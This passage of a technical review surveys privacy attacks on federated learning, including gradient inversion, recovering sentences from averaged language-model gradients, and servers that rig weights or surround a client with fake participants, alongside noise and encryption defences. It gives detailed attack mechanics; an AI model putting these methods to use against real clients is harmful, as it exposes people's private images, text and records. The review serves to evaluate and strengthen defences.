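With this improvement, the attack recovered recognisable content from 16 small images in one version of ResNet-18, but nothing meaningful from another version that differs only in the order of its layers. On networks built for full-size photographs it failed almost completely, even with a single image and known labels. Only Swin-T, an image transformer, leaked some rough structure, and this disappeared when the batch held two images. Three object detectors, which locate objects in a picture, leaked nothing in normal training.

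Valadi's group also developed a test to show why an attack fails. At points on the straight line from random noise to the client's image, it compares how much the gradient mismatch falls after a step towards the image and after each of ten random steps of the same length. For the detectors in normal training, at least one random step reduced the mismatch more in 88% to 97% of comparisons, so the mismatch does not reliably guide a search from noise towards the image. For two other networks, the step towards the image was nearly always the best, yet the attack still failed. When the group started the attack from a corrupted copy of the client's image, the result was only as good as the copy. They conclude that the gradients of these networks probably do not contain enough recoverable information.

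The paper lists several limits to its conclusion. Its experiments tested one image per setting and excluded learned priors, which are models an attacker has trained to capture what typical images look like. GradViT, an earlier attack, used statistics from a pre-trained network to reconstruct full-size images from the gradients of vision transformers. The small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging also resemble the ones that leaked.

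### A stronger attack from an honest-but-curious server

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. An older attack stopped when its gradient was still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's. Adding strong random noise to the original images moved the gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack ended further from the client's gradient than a badly corrupted copy of the images would be.

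The FedLeak attack changes the search in two ways. It matches only the largest half of the gradient values, because the small ones mostly make the search harder. At each step it also computes the direction of improvement at both the current guess and a nearby point, then blends the two, which shortens the step when they disagree. The server follows the protocol and has neither the BatchNorm statistics nor any data like the client's.

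With batches of 16 images and a pre-trained ten-layer ResNet, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 23.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.9 to 11.3 for three older attacks. It reached 20.1 on ImageNet and 18.4 on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. When each client took 12 local steps on the tissue images, PSNR fell to 13.6, but three volunteers judged that one in five reconstructions still clearly showed the same thing as the original. The average LPIPS in that test was 0.34, far above the level that Du's group treats as unrecognisable. Scores on images of different sizes are not strictly comparable, but that cut-off probably misses some real leaks.

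The two groups also disagree about whether an update determines the data behind it. Du and colleagues proved that when a batch contains more values than the model has parameters, some other batch always produces the same gradient. Fan's group replies that models usually have far more parameters than the data has values, but this isn't true of all its own experiments. In one, a batch of 64 colour photographs of skin lesions at 224 × 224 pixels had 9.6 million values, about twice the number of weights in the network, yet FedLeak scored 22.2. The penalty for abrupt jumps between pixels probably ruled out most of the other batches with the same gradient, since few of them look like photographs.

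FedLeak is harder to reconcile with the results of Valadi's group. FedLeak scored 15.6 on a vision transformer with batches of 32, while Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise from a vision transformer trained on a single image. Their attack used neither of FedLeak's two changes. For the other networks, BatchNorm's behaviour during training may matter, since the resistant version of ResNet-18 started leaking once its BatchNorm layers used stored averages instead of the current batch's values. PSNR also rises when an attack gets the overall colour right, which is easier for tissue slides because they look much alike. For a hospital with a small network, FedLeak is the more relevant result.

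### Servers that tamper with the weights

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious server that may change the model's weights but not its architecture. In an ordinary linear layer near the end of the network, the server gives every neuron the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron switches on at a different threshold. Suppose the weighted sum is 0.3 for one image and 0.8 for another, and the thresholds include 0 and 0.5. Both images switch on the neuron at 0, but only the second switches on the neuron at 0.5. Dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the layer's input for the second image. Subtracting the second image's share from the other neuron's gradients and dividing again gives the input for the first.

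The server now has each image's internal representation and must recover the pixels from it. ARES relies on the fact that a photograph can be described by a fairly small number of wave patterns, which is also what makes JPEG compression possible. The server gives the first layer random weights, so that different combinations of patterns produce different representations, and sets the later convolutional layers to pass their input through unchanged. It then looks for the smallest combination of patterns that would produce the representation it has.

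On a small four-layer network, this method reconstructed batches of 32 images with no visible loss whenever each image activated a neuron that no other image in the batch did. At a batch size of 256, the average PSNR on ImageNet fell from 105 to 42. These scores may not be comparable with those in other papers, because Gong and colleagues equate a mean squared error of 0.25 with 54 decibels. That is right only if brightness runs from 0 to 255, but their analysis assumes inputs with a standard deviation of 1. Their scores for FedLeak also mostly match those in Fan's paper, where the target was a pre-trained ResNet, so they can't be used to compare the two attacks on the same network. Gong's attack also recovered long runs of exact words from Wikipedia text, mixed with fragments of other sentences.

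In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed how an attacker can check whether a reconstructed row of numbers is correct. Tables of numbers had seemed safer because an attacker cannot tell by looking whether a row of ages and working hours is right. Their malicious server gives the neurons of the first layer identical weights, so that the neurons' thresholds cut the range of possible records into parallel slices. Subtracting the rescaled gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contributions of the records in the slice between them, or zero if the slice is empty.

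For every other slice, the server sends the model out again with thresholds that divide the slice more finely. It also changes the last layer, which alters how strongly each record counts in the sum. It then checks whether the old sum is a combination of the new ones. The check succeeds if each record now has a slice to itself. It fails if two records still share a slice, because their proportions in the sum have changed since the last round.

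A client held 2,048 census records and sent one gradient per round, computed on all of them. The server recovered every record in 11 rounds and confirmed them all in the twelfth, with no false records. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with a hint about the data. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 wrong ones, and the attacker could not tell which were correct.

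Both attacks give many neurons identical weights, which a client could look for. The tabular attack also needs the same client, with the same data, over repeated rounds. Diana and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied how well the tabular attack works against privacy defences. Its check depends on exact equalities, so even slight noise would probably break the check, although the server might still recover approximate records.

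### What noise does to the attacks

Many experimenters add a small random number to every value without clipping the gradient first, so their noise provides no ε guarantee. The same noise may hide the short gradient of a typical image but barely change the long gradient of an unusual one.

| Experiment | Noise | Reconstruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two earlier studies cited by Huang and colleagues | Gaussian or Laplace, no ε | Stopped only by strong noise | Over 30% lower on CIFAR-10 |
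| Du and colleagues | Several strengths, best result chosen | Mostly unrecognisable | Mostly within a 30% loss |
| Fan and colleagues | DP-SGD plus a second defence, ε labelled 100 to 100,000 | Some content at 1,000 and above, none at 100 | About 50% for single defences that hid the images, against 85% without any |
| Gong and colleagues | Laplace, ε labelled 10 | PSNR of about 20 | Drops sharply at smaller budgets, no figures |
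| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | DP-SGD at several budgets | Much worse than without noise | Moderate loss |
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | A penalty during training instead of DP-SGD | Still works | Little loss |

The two earlier studies, from 2019 and 2020, set the pattern for later ones. Huang and colleagues left a comparison with DP-SGD for later because developers usually pre-train DP-SGD models on public data, which makes them hard to compare fairly with models trained from scratch. Du's group is more optimistic, partly because it accepts an accuracy loss of up to 30%. Its best defence was quantisation, which stores each gradient value in a few bits. With two bits per value, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 lost no more than 5% in accuracy and the attacks failed. Clipping alone had almost no effect on the attacks, even when the limit was tight enough to harm the model. This is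 expected because many attacks compare only the directions of gradients.

In contrast, Fan's group found that quantisation was the only defence that completely hid its tissue images when clients took one local step, but it left the model with 10% accuracy. The 50% in the table is for clients that take 12 local steps, which make reconstruction harder even without a defence.

In the combined test of DP-SGD and Soteria, a defence that prunes selected gradient values, the actual privacy budgets are larger than the stated ones. Fan and colleagues set the noise multiplier to √(2 ln(1/δ))/ε, which gives 0.048 for a stated ε of 100, but this formula is reliable only for budgets up to about 1. At that noise level, the exact ε of a single release is about 300, and more rounds increase it. The attack failed even though differential privacy guarantees almost nothing at such a large ε.

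The size of the model explains why. Noise of 0.048 on each of about 4.9 million weights adds up to a vector with a length of about 106. If the client follows the usual DP-SGD procedure, it adds this noise to the sum of 16 gradients, each clipped to length 1, so the sum has a length of at most 16. At a label of 1,000, the noise vector has a length of about 11, and images start to appear. Gradient matching compares whole vectors, so it fails once noise dominates them. An attacker with a shortlist of candidates needs to look only along the few directions in which the candidates differ, and these contain very little of the noise. This is how the informed attacker in the experiments on DP-SGD could pick out the right image at far smaller budgets.

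The result for ARES has the opposite problem, because the attack succeeded at a privacy budget that should have stopped it. Under a pure guarantee with ε = 10, an attacker's chance of recovering a photograph is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of a blind guess, and a blind guess at a detailed photograph practically never succeeds. The noise was therefore probably too small to provide that guarantee. Laplace noise has to be scaled to the sum of the absolute values of all the coordinates, which can reach 1,000 for a gradient with a million coordinates and a length of 1. Noise scaled to a single coordinate would be 1,000 times too small.

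Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared DP-SGD with PDP-SGD, a variant that adds a penalty to the model's error during training (explicit regularisation). DP-SGD made reconstruction from intercepted gradients much harder. PDP-SGD kept the model accurate but did not stop the attack. If the penalty is the only change, the client's gradient is still an exact function of its data, and an attacker who knows the penalty can include it when matching gradients. A method with "differential privacy" in its name can therefore give no protection against reconstruction. They tested a representative attack on a fairly simple classification task, so their result for DP-SGD doesn't show what a stronger attacker could recover.

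### Why a failed attack proves little

Although a successful attack proves that an update leaks, a failed one shows only that one method did not work on one network and a few images. The cause of failure is sometimes trivial, such as limited numerical precision. Valadi's group attacked the object detector YOLOv8-nano while its BatchNorm layers used stored averages, and got a uniform grey-like image. The mismatch between gradients varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole path to the right answer, which is too little for the single-precision arithmetic most attacks use. With double precision, the same attack produced faint but visible content.

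More often, experiments use an attacker who has not adapted to the defence. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues suggested setting small gradient values to zero, and found that removing more than 70% of them made images unrecognisable. Huang's group pointed out that this figure came from a weak attack and might not hold against a better one. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also seemed to protect clients until attackers learned to infer which neurons were off when batches were small. InstaHide, a defence that Huang and others proposed in 2020, blends each private image with several others and flips the signs of random pixels. Another team then designed an attack against it and recovered private images from a small dataset. The attack used the blended images, not gradients, so an attacker in federated learning would have a harder task.

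Yue, Jin and colleagues made the same point about updates in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2023). Several defences that compress or perturb the update had stopped earlier attacks, so the group designed an attack for these updates. It searches for a smaller version of each image, which leaves fewer unknowns, and uses a trained model to restore the detail. The attack recovered images that the defences should have hidden. Du's group later included it in their tests and still concluded that simple processing is enough. But on the tissue images with batches of 16, the 2023 attack reaches a PSNR of only 11.3, while FedLeak reaches 18.4. Testing a defence only against the 2023 attack would therefore have overestimated its protection against attacks available two years later.

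Defenders also have to consider future attacks, because a server can store updates and try again when better methods appear. Most of these experiments use the update from a single round, but a server that receives updates computed from the same client's data in many rounds can combine them. An ε that counts every round accounts for this, while a test on one update doesn't. Average scores also hide differences between clients. In the hardest FedLeak setting, the average score suggests that little leaked, but volunteers still recognised one image in five.

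Generative models will probably make weak noise less useful as a defence. *GUIDE* (Carletti et al., 2025) uses denoising models to improve reconstructions, and Scale-MIA, another recent attack, trains a decoder on data like the client's, which makes it less sensitive to noise. The results need careful reading, because a denoiser can invent convincing details that were never in the client's image. No denoiser can exceed a proven limit on reconstruction, and at a small ε that limit leaves almost nothing to recover. At an ε in the hundreds the proven limits are loose, so a better denoiser could recover images that today's attacks miss.

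## Attack experiments on encrypted and summed updates

Encrypted aggregation stops a server from reading any single update, so an attacker trying to reconstruct a training example has to work from the sum. Many designs treat that sum as safe to share, assuming that combining many people's contributions hides each one. Researchers have tested this assumption by attacking summed updates. They have also attacked updates that clients only partly encrypted to save time and bandwidth.

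### Recovering sentences from an average

In the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It subtracts its own share from the average gradient and reads from the input table which words the other clients used. It then has to work out which words belong together and in what order.

The attack builds candidate sentences one word at a time. In the gradient of the model's output layer, the row for each word is roughly a sum of the model's internal states at every point where that word came next. For each unfinished sentence, the attacker runs a copy of the model and looks for words whose rows point in a similar direction to the resulting state. The attack also favours words to which the model gives high probability. When Shrikanth's group removed the comparison of directions, the attack recovered nothing. Without the preference for likely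 text, it recovered about half as many sentences as the full attack.

Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker checks each one against the average. If a word occurs in only one of 128 equally weighted sentences, the average should contain that word's gradient at 1/128 of the strength that its sentence would produce alone. Candidates that join parts of two people's sentences fail because the strengths don't agree. The attacker accepts a candidate if at least three words pass with nearly the same strength and one of them is close to the end of the sentence. It then subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences and searches again. Words that several sentences shared may now belong to only one, so new candidates pass. With four clients holding 32 movie-review sentences each, the first round recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more rounds recovered another 49.

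The group attacked three language models, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, using movie reviews, emails from the company Enron and medical text. In the main experiments, 4 to 32 clients contributed to the average, which combined 256 to 65,536 tokens (words or word fragments). Earlier attacks on text stop working once the number of tokens reaches the length of the model's internal vectors, which is 768 in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. The new attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages with up to four times that many tokens. It recovered a street address, phone numbers and a note about a doctor's appointment from one average over 128 Enron sentences.

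| Setting (Pythia-160M, movie reviews) | Sentences recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| 4 clients, 32 sentences each | 100 of 128 |
| The same, with clipping | 100 of 128 |
| The same, weighted by each client's amount of data | 101 of 128 |
| The same, with Gaussian noise at any tested strength | 0 of 128 |
| The same, with the FedAdam optimiser on the server | 0 of 128 |
| 4 clients, 128 shorter sentences each | 40.8% |
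| 64 clients, 8 shorter sentences each | 43.2% |

In the last two rows the average contains 512 sentences, and the attack did about equally well whether they came from 4 clients or 64. Adding clients therefore gave no more protection than adding the same number of sentences from existing clients. Recovery approached zero in the largest sums, where fewer words are unique to one sentence. If no candidate passes the check, the attacker has nothing to subtract. This attack would probably fail in a round with thousands of phones but might succeed in one with ten hospitals.

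The results also depend on the model. In Pythia and GPT-J, part of the first layer processes each word without its context, which lets the attacker separate the gradient word by word. GPT-2 doesn't have this property, and a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exact. The group reports that every accepted sentence was correct in its main setting, but with longer emails of up to 96 tokens, a third were wrong.

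Three older attacks recovered no exact sentences in any setting. This measure slightly understates the performance of one of them, DAGER, which cannot recover the last word of a sentence and so scores zero even when it finds all the others. The new attack also did better on partial matches in almost every setting.

### What the defence test shows

Clipping the gradient failed because the attacker estimates the strength of each sentence anyway. Shrikanth's group also tried 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, and recovery stayed the same.

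Gaussian noise cut exact recovery from 100 of 128 sentences to none at every strength the group tested. The group reported neither an ε for these strengths nor the accuracy of a model trained with them, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy the noise takes away at a given level of privacy. It also does not show that weak noise is enough, because this attack relies on two steps that slight noise breaks. It finds the word list by looking for rows that are not exactly zero, and it accepts a word only if its gradients match to within about half a percent. An attacker who kept only the largest rows and accepted looser matches might still recover some text, but the group did not test this.

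FedAdam stopped the attack for a different reason. In the first round, it divides each value of the average by roughly its own size, leaving little more than a plus or minus sign. Shrikanth's group warns that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

### Images in a sum

Recovering and subtracting also works on images if the network starts with a linear layer. When a neuron in that layer responds to only one image, dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives that image. *Cascading Gradient Inversion* adds a step in which the attacker computes the recovered image's gradient and subtracts it from every neuron's summed gradients. If a neuron responded to that image and one other, its remaining gradients come only from the other. In the earlier example with two images, the summed gradients are (0.34, 0.48) for the weights and 0.8 for the bias. Subtracting the first image's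 (0.10, 0.45) and 0.5 leaves (0.24, 0.03) and 0.3, and dividing gives the second image, (0.8, 0.1).

In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, an honest-but-curious server recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. When the server set the biases so that each neuron responded to a chosen number of images, it recovered more than 90% of the images in batches of several hundred. Earlier attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the server had altered the weights.

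These batches came from a single client, but the arithmetic is the same for a sum over clients. If 16 clients each take one plain gradient step on eight images and all images count equally, the average of their gradients is the gradient of a batch of 128. However, the network had only two layers and random weights. The attack also does not cover convolutional layers, which most networks for photographs start with.

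Sums reveal much less when clients train only a small part of the model. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a sketch-recognition model whose clients updated only the last layer, which holds 12,810 of the model's 970,762 weights. They attacked averages over 1, 2, 5 and 10 clients to infer how many drawings of each class the clients held. The attack recovered 87.5% of the labels with one client. With five or ten it recovered 75%, less than the 80% an attacker would get by assuming equal numbers of every class. The averages still leaked some information, since with two or more clients the attack never assigned a drawing to either of the two classes that no client had. The attack may have done poorly partly because the clients held unusual drawings, while it estimated each class's gradient from typical ones.

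### Surrounding one client with fake participants

A server that chooses who takes part can keep other real clients' updates out of the sum. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, attacked a system that combines secure aggregation with distributed noise. The server fills a round with one real client and many fake ones that it controls. The fake clients send zeros, so the decrypted sum is the real client's update plus its small share of the noise.

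With 100 participants, a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.1 for the whole sum, each participant's share of the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The server also sets the weights of a linear layer so that each neuron responds to few images. Some images then appear alone in the gradients of as many as 70 of the layer's 1,000 neurons, which gives the server up to 70 copies of the same image. Each copy contains different noise, so the server groups similar copies and averages them, which cuts the noise to about an eighth when there are 70 copies.

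Clipping does not prevent this, because it limits the length of the whole layer's gradient, not each neuron's share of it. Boenisch's group showed that the server can add a nonexistent class and connect it to only 100 of the 1,000 neurons. The model's mistakes then produce large gradients in those neurons and small ones elsewhere, so the images in the large gradients stand out from the noise.

The server doesn't have to control everyone else in the round. In a test with 50 participants who each held 20 images, the group varied the number of real ones:

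| Real participants, including the target | Target's images that the server could separate from the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

The group's text gives 95% for the first row instead of 87%. The separated images still contain noise and vary a lot in quality. Some CIFAR-10 reconstructions resemble the originals, while noise or a second image hides others.

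The attacked system had little formal protection. Its noise multiplier of 0.1 corresponds to an ε of about 90 for a single round, even if every participant is honest. With a multiplier of 4, which gives an ε of about 1.2 for a round, each of the 100 participants would add noise of 0.4, 40 times as much as in the experiment, and the reconstructions would be much worse. But the target's own noise alone would still give an ε of about 13, and each participant's share of the noise shrinks as the number of participants grows.

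### How realistic the fake participants are

The security proofs for secure aggregation assume a minimum number of honest clients, and the attack violates this assumption without breaking the cryptography. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the operator would do. Boenisch's group points out that the server normally registers new clients and picks the participants in every round, and that clients cannot check who the others are. They also describe a server that misbehaves in only a few rounds, which makes the attack hard to notice and leaves the model useful. Two or three colluding employees might be enough, since a few people can approve code changes at many companies.

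Boenisch and colleagues' main evidence that an operator can add fake clients to a working system comes from Google's keyboard app, Gboard. For a 2020 study on training language models that do not memorise user data, Google researchers added 189 simulated devices to the app's federated training alongside real users. The study shows that this is possible, but the researchers did not surround a particular user with simulated devices. Rounds in large deployments can have hundreds or thousands of participants, so an attacker would need many more devices or a way to make the round smaller. Boenisch's group calls this a strong adversary and expects the cost to limit such attacks to organisations that can afford it.

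Another objection is that the company running the server usually writes the app too, so it could change the app to read someone's data without any reconstruction. This weakens the case against distributed noise in particular, but it applies equally to local noise, which also depends on the app working as intended. The attack matters most when someone, such as an intruder or a small group of employees, controls the server and can register devices but cannot release a new version of the app.

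### Whether clients could notice

Making clients prove that they computed their updates correctly does not stop fake participants. A fake client can train on real data, add real noise and pass every check, and the server can still subtract its update from the sum because it knows what the fake client sent. Registering clients' identities doesn't help if the server can register its own devices. Some systems detect groups of fake clients from similarities between their updates, but they assume that the server is honest. A more promising change is to let clients decide at random when to take part, which makes it harder for the server to choose whose updates are summed with a target's.

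Clients might also check whether the server has altered the model. An added layer is easier to spot than changed weights, which is one reason Boenisch's group changed the weights. They argue that no check can reliably tell rigged weights from the results of ordinary training, because training involves randomness and a client sees only the rounds it takes part in. *Cascading Gradient Inversion*, by contrast, describes attacks that alter the model as often easy to detect. Neither group tested a detector. Some alterations leave visible patterns, but a client has to know which ones to look for. Such checks also don't help against attacks that work on an unaltered model.

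In an attack by Pasquini and colleagues, which Boenisch's group describes, the server needs no fake clients. It sends different models to different clients. Every client except the target gets a model that produces an update of zero, so the sum contains only the target's update. Publishing each version of the model would let clients check that they all received the same one. Distributed noise can also work against this attack, since the other clients add their full shares of noise to their zero updates.

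### What central noise hides, and from whom

Central noise limits what other clients can learn, but the server reads the updates before it adds the noise. The noise therefore does not weaken any attack by the server on a single client's update, and the operator's announced ε applies only to what the operator releases afterwards.

Adding secure aggregation protects clients better than central noise alone, because an honest-but-curious server then sees only the sum of their updates. But that sum contains no noise, so attacks like that of Shrikanth's group would work for the server even though they fail for the clients. If a malicious server surrounds one client with fake ones, it gets that client's exact update. The table compares the protection that client has left in a single round with 100 participants, a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 4.

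| Who adds the noise | Noise per coordinate in the isolated update | Target's ε against the server, at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Each client, in full (local noise) | 4 | 1.2 |
| Each client, a share (distributed noise) | 0.4 | 13 |
| The server (central noise) | 0 | No limit |

Boenisch's group concluded that people should join such a system only if they trust the server or if their own device adds enough noise to protect them by itself. The group also considered a protocol in which participants jointly add the full noise to the sum before the server can see it, but expected this to need too much communication to be practical for models with many parameters.

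### Encrypting only part of an update

Homomorphic encryption makes updates much larger and slower to process, so several systems use selective encryption, meaning they encrypt only the values they consider most revealing and send the rest unencrypted. The server adds the encrypted values without reading them, but anyone who sees the update can run a reconstruction attack on the unencrypted values. The safety of this approach depends on which values the clients encrypt and how many.

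In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of choosing which gradient values to encrypt: the largest values, those with the largest product of gradient and weight, those that change most when the input changes, and those belonging to the largest weights. The attacker knew the model and the label, and searched for an input whose gradients matched the unencrypted values. Each update came from a single example, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

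The group attacked images with the 2020 method of Geiping's group. They attacked text with LAMP, which combines gradient matching with a language model, and DAGER, which tests which words are consistent with the gradients of the attention layers. They counted images as protected when LPIPS was 0.3 or more, and text when a word-overlap score, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.2 or less. The table shows the smallest share of the update that a client had to encrypt to reach these levels. Where it gives two figures, they are for two sets of sentences.

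| Attack and model | Largest gradients | Gradient times weight | Most sensitive to the input | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping's attack, LeNet | 20% | 20% | 30% | Not reached |
| Geiping's attack, small convolutional network | 20% | 30% | 30% | Not reached |
| LAMP, BERT | 40% | 60% | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | 10%, 10% | 50%, 30% | Not reached, 60% | Not reached |
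| DAGER, GPT-2 | 1%, 1% | 4%, 2% | 0.5%, 0.2% | 0.2%, 0.2% |

Encrypting the largest gradients was the best choice overall, and it needs no extra measurements because clients already compute the gradients. Measuring sensitivity to the input took about 57 minutes for BERT, even with an approximation. The best choice depends on the attack, though, and a defence tested only against DAGER can fail against LAMP. Encrypting the gradients of the largest weights stopped DAGER at 0.2% but never stopped LAMP in the range tested. Encrypting whole attention layers, about 23% of GPT-2's update, also stopped DAGER completely, but LAMP still reached a word-overlap score of 0.71.

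Gu's group also used lenient thresholds for protection. In the FedLeak experiments, volunteers recognised some reconstructions at an average LPIPS of 0.34, which the group would count as protected. The group's results varied a lot between examples, and it tested only ten images and at most ten sentences from each text collection.

None of the three attacks was designed for partly encrypted updates, in which the unencrypted values can still leak private data. In a linear first layer, if only one image activates a neuron, that neuron's weight gradients are the image multiplied by a single number. Suppose a client encrypts the bias gradient and the largest 20% of the weight gradients in each neuron's row. The attacker can no longer recover the image by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient, but the other 80% of the row is still proportional to the corresponding pixels, and the positions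 of the encrypted values reveal where the brightest pixels are. In a language model with separate input and output tables, one unencrypted nonzero value in a word's row of the input table's gradient is enough to show that the word occurred in the text.

### How large the encrypted part has to be

Attack experiments cannot rule out better attacks, so Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, calculated a lower limit on the reconstruction error for three image models. The limit rises as clients encrypt more and falls as the model gets larger. For MobileNetV3, with 1.6 million parameters, and ResNet-18, with 11.2 million, the limit stayed low until clients encrypted about 90% of the update.

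A low limit means that the proof gives little assurance, not that an attack would succeed. The limit is low partly because so many values remain unencrypted. If a client encrypts 90% of a ResNet-18 update, the attacker still sees 1.1 million numbers, or about 365 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-100 picture. With LeNet, which has 88,648 parameters, encrypting 20% leaves about 23 numbers per value. Selective encryption therefore gives the weakest assurance for large models, where full encryption adds the most overhead and reducing it would be most useful.

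The calculation also assumes a little noise on the unencrypted values, and the limit rises as that noise gets stronger. In training without any encryption, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ made no difference to the final loss. A standard deviation of 10⁻³ raised ResNet-18's loss from 1.64 to 2.55, and at 1 or above the models learned nothing. The group did not clip the gradients in this test, so these noise levels have no ε.

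### Adding noise to the unencrypted part

*SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) combines selective encryption with local noise. Each client scores its parameters by their squared gradients, rescales the scores within each layer and marks every parameter that scores above a threshold. The clients then compare their lists. If enough of them marked a parameter, they all encrypt it with CKKS. If only a few did, those clients keep their own version and do not send it. The clients clip the remaining values and add Gaussian noise. One server adds up the updates, and a separate trusted server holds the key and decrypts the total.

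The best version of SelectiveShield classified 58.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with an ε of 1 and the images divided unevenly among 20 clients. Two other selective-encryption systems reached 57.1% and 56.6%, and DP-SGD reached 49.2%. On CIFAR-100, the best version of SelectiveShield reached 41.6% and the best alternative reached 32.9%. Li, Yan and Liu did not include an undefended model in these comparisons, so the results do not show the full loss of accuracy from each defence. SelectiveShield's small lead on CIFAR-10 also depends on the threshold, since another version reached only 54.2%.

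To test the encryption alone, the group removed the noise and ran an attack that recovers labels. When clients encrypted 29% of the parameters and withheld another 13%, the attack correctly inferred whether a client had any examples of a class for only 40% of the classes. At a threshold of 0.2, clients encrypted just 0.45% of the parameters, and the attack was right for 90% of the classes. The accuracy experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used thresholds of 0.2 to 0.5. If the encrypted share was similar in those experiments, nearly all the protection came from the noise.

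The ε of 1 applies only to the values that receive noise. It does not cover the encrypted values, which contain no noise and become part of the shared model once the key server decrypts their total. It also leaves out the lists of marked parameters, which clients work out from their private data and exchange with one another.

Li, Yan and Liu assume an honest-but-curious server and clients that follow the protocol. A malicious server with enough fake clients could exploit the way clients choose what to encrypt by having the fake clients mark every parameter, so that the real client encrypts its whole update and adds no noise. The fake clients would then receive the new model like any other participant, and the server could subtract their known updates to get the real client's exact update.

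## Training experiments on accuracy, time and bandwidth

Noise reduces a model's accuracy, and encryption takes extra time and bandwidth. The proofs give a rough estimate of these effects, but measuring them requires training a model. An accuracy figure for a private model is hard to interpret without the dataset, the number of clients, the privacy budget ε, what the guarantee covers and the accuracy of the same model without a defence. Published results often omit one of these.

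### Local and central noise on the same task

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, trained the same models with each kind of noise, mainly to test whether noise stops backdoor attacks, in which a malicious client secretly teaches the model a wrong answer. Every round therefore included one attacker. The accuracies below are for the model's ordinary task.

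| Dataset and participants | No defence | Local noise | Central noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits), 2,400 | 92% | 62–69% at ε = 3, 82% at 7.5 | 78% at ε = 3, 83% at 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 100 | 84% | 67% at ε = 2.5, 79% at 7 | 78% at ε = 2.8, 82% at 6 |
| Reddit (predicting the next word), 51,548 | About 20% | 15% at ε = 1.7 | 16% at ε = 1.2 |
| Sentiment140 (mood of tweets), 660,120 | About 80% | 58% at ε = 1.9 | 55% at ε = 2.2 |

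The first row shows a range because the text gives both figures. Central noise usually did better, though by much less than the proofs suggest for so many clients. The gap was smaller because the local guarantee covers one record, while the central one covers everything a participant holds. An EMNIST participant held 100 images, so a local ε of 3 per image could add up to 300 for all 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Central noise gave participants far stronger protection against other clients and outsiders, but none against the server.

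In *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security*, Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2025) defined both guarantees for a single data element. All five clients took part in each of the 50 training rounds. Each cell gives the accuracy with central noise, then with local noise.

| Budget | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CHMNIST (tissue images) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
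| No noise | 99% | 83% | 84% | 76% |
| ε = 20 | 98%, 86% | 81%, 45% | 83%, 27% | 63%, 2% |
| ε = 10 | 87%, 78% | 77%, 20% | 76%, 23% | 23%, 2% |
| ε = 5 | 77%, 71% | 57%, 17% | 52%, 22% | 2%, 1% |

These results are the best of five runs, so a typical run would do worse. Zhang's group calls the loss of accuracy modest for tasks of moderate complexity. That is fair for central noise at ε = 15 or 20, but under local noise the models learned little except on handwritten characters. For comparison, random guessing on CIFAR-100 is right 1% of the time.

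The gap is surprisingly large. With five clients, local noise should make the noise in the average only about 2.2 times larger than central noise does. Halving ε from 10 to 5 roughly doubles the noise, and under central noise that cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 77% to 57%, not to 20%. The two versions therefore probably differ in more than where they add noise, for example in how often they clip. Another system, PrivateFL, had reported much better CIFAR-100 results with local noise, but Zhang and colleagues found that these relied on unusual model architectures, and they could not reproduce them with the released code in their own set-up.

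Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026), in *Private Computation Space*, compared local and central noise on farm data. In New York, two greenhouses and a field site trained a model to outline the leaves of plants that change colour when the soil lacks nitrogen. In California, ten weather stations trained a model to predict how much water the land would lose the next day. A record was one image or one day's measurements. The image score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and R² is the share of the variation in water loss that the model explains. Both have a maximum of 1.

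| Training method | Leaf outlines, 3 sites, 1,090 images | Water loss, 10 stations, 34,107 records |
|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Federated, no noise | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Federated, central noise | 0.71 at ε = 10 | 0.84 at ε = 10.49 |
| Federated, local noise | 0.55 at ε = 100 | 0.83 at ε ≈ 63 |
| Best site training alone | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Worst site training alone | 0.58 | 0.77 |

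Lei and colleagues recommend central noise, which the server adds inside tamper-resistant hardware so that the cloud provider cannot read the updates. They stress the gain over the worst single site, 22% for leaves and 9% for water loss. But the best site in each project would have done slightly better by training alone without noise. A farm or hospital with good data therefore has less reason to join once the shared model contains noise.

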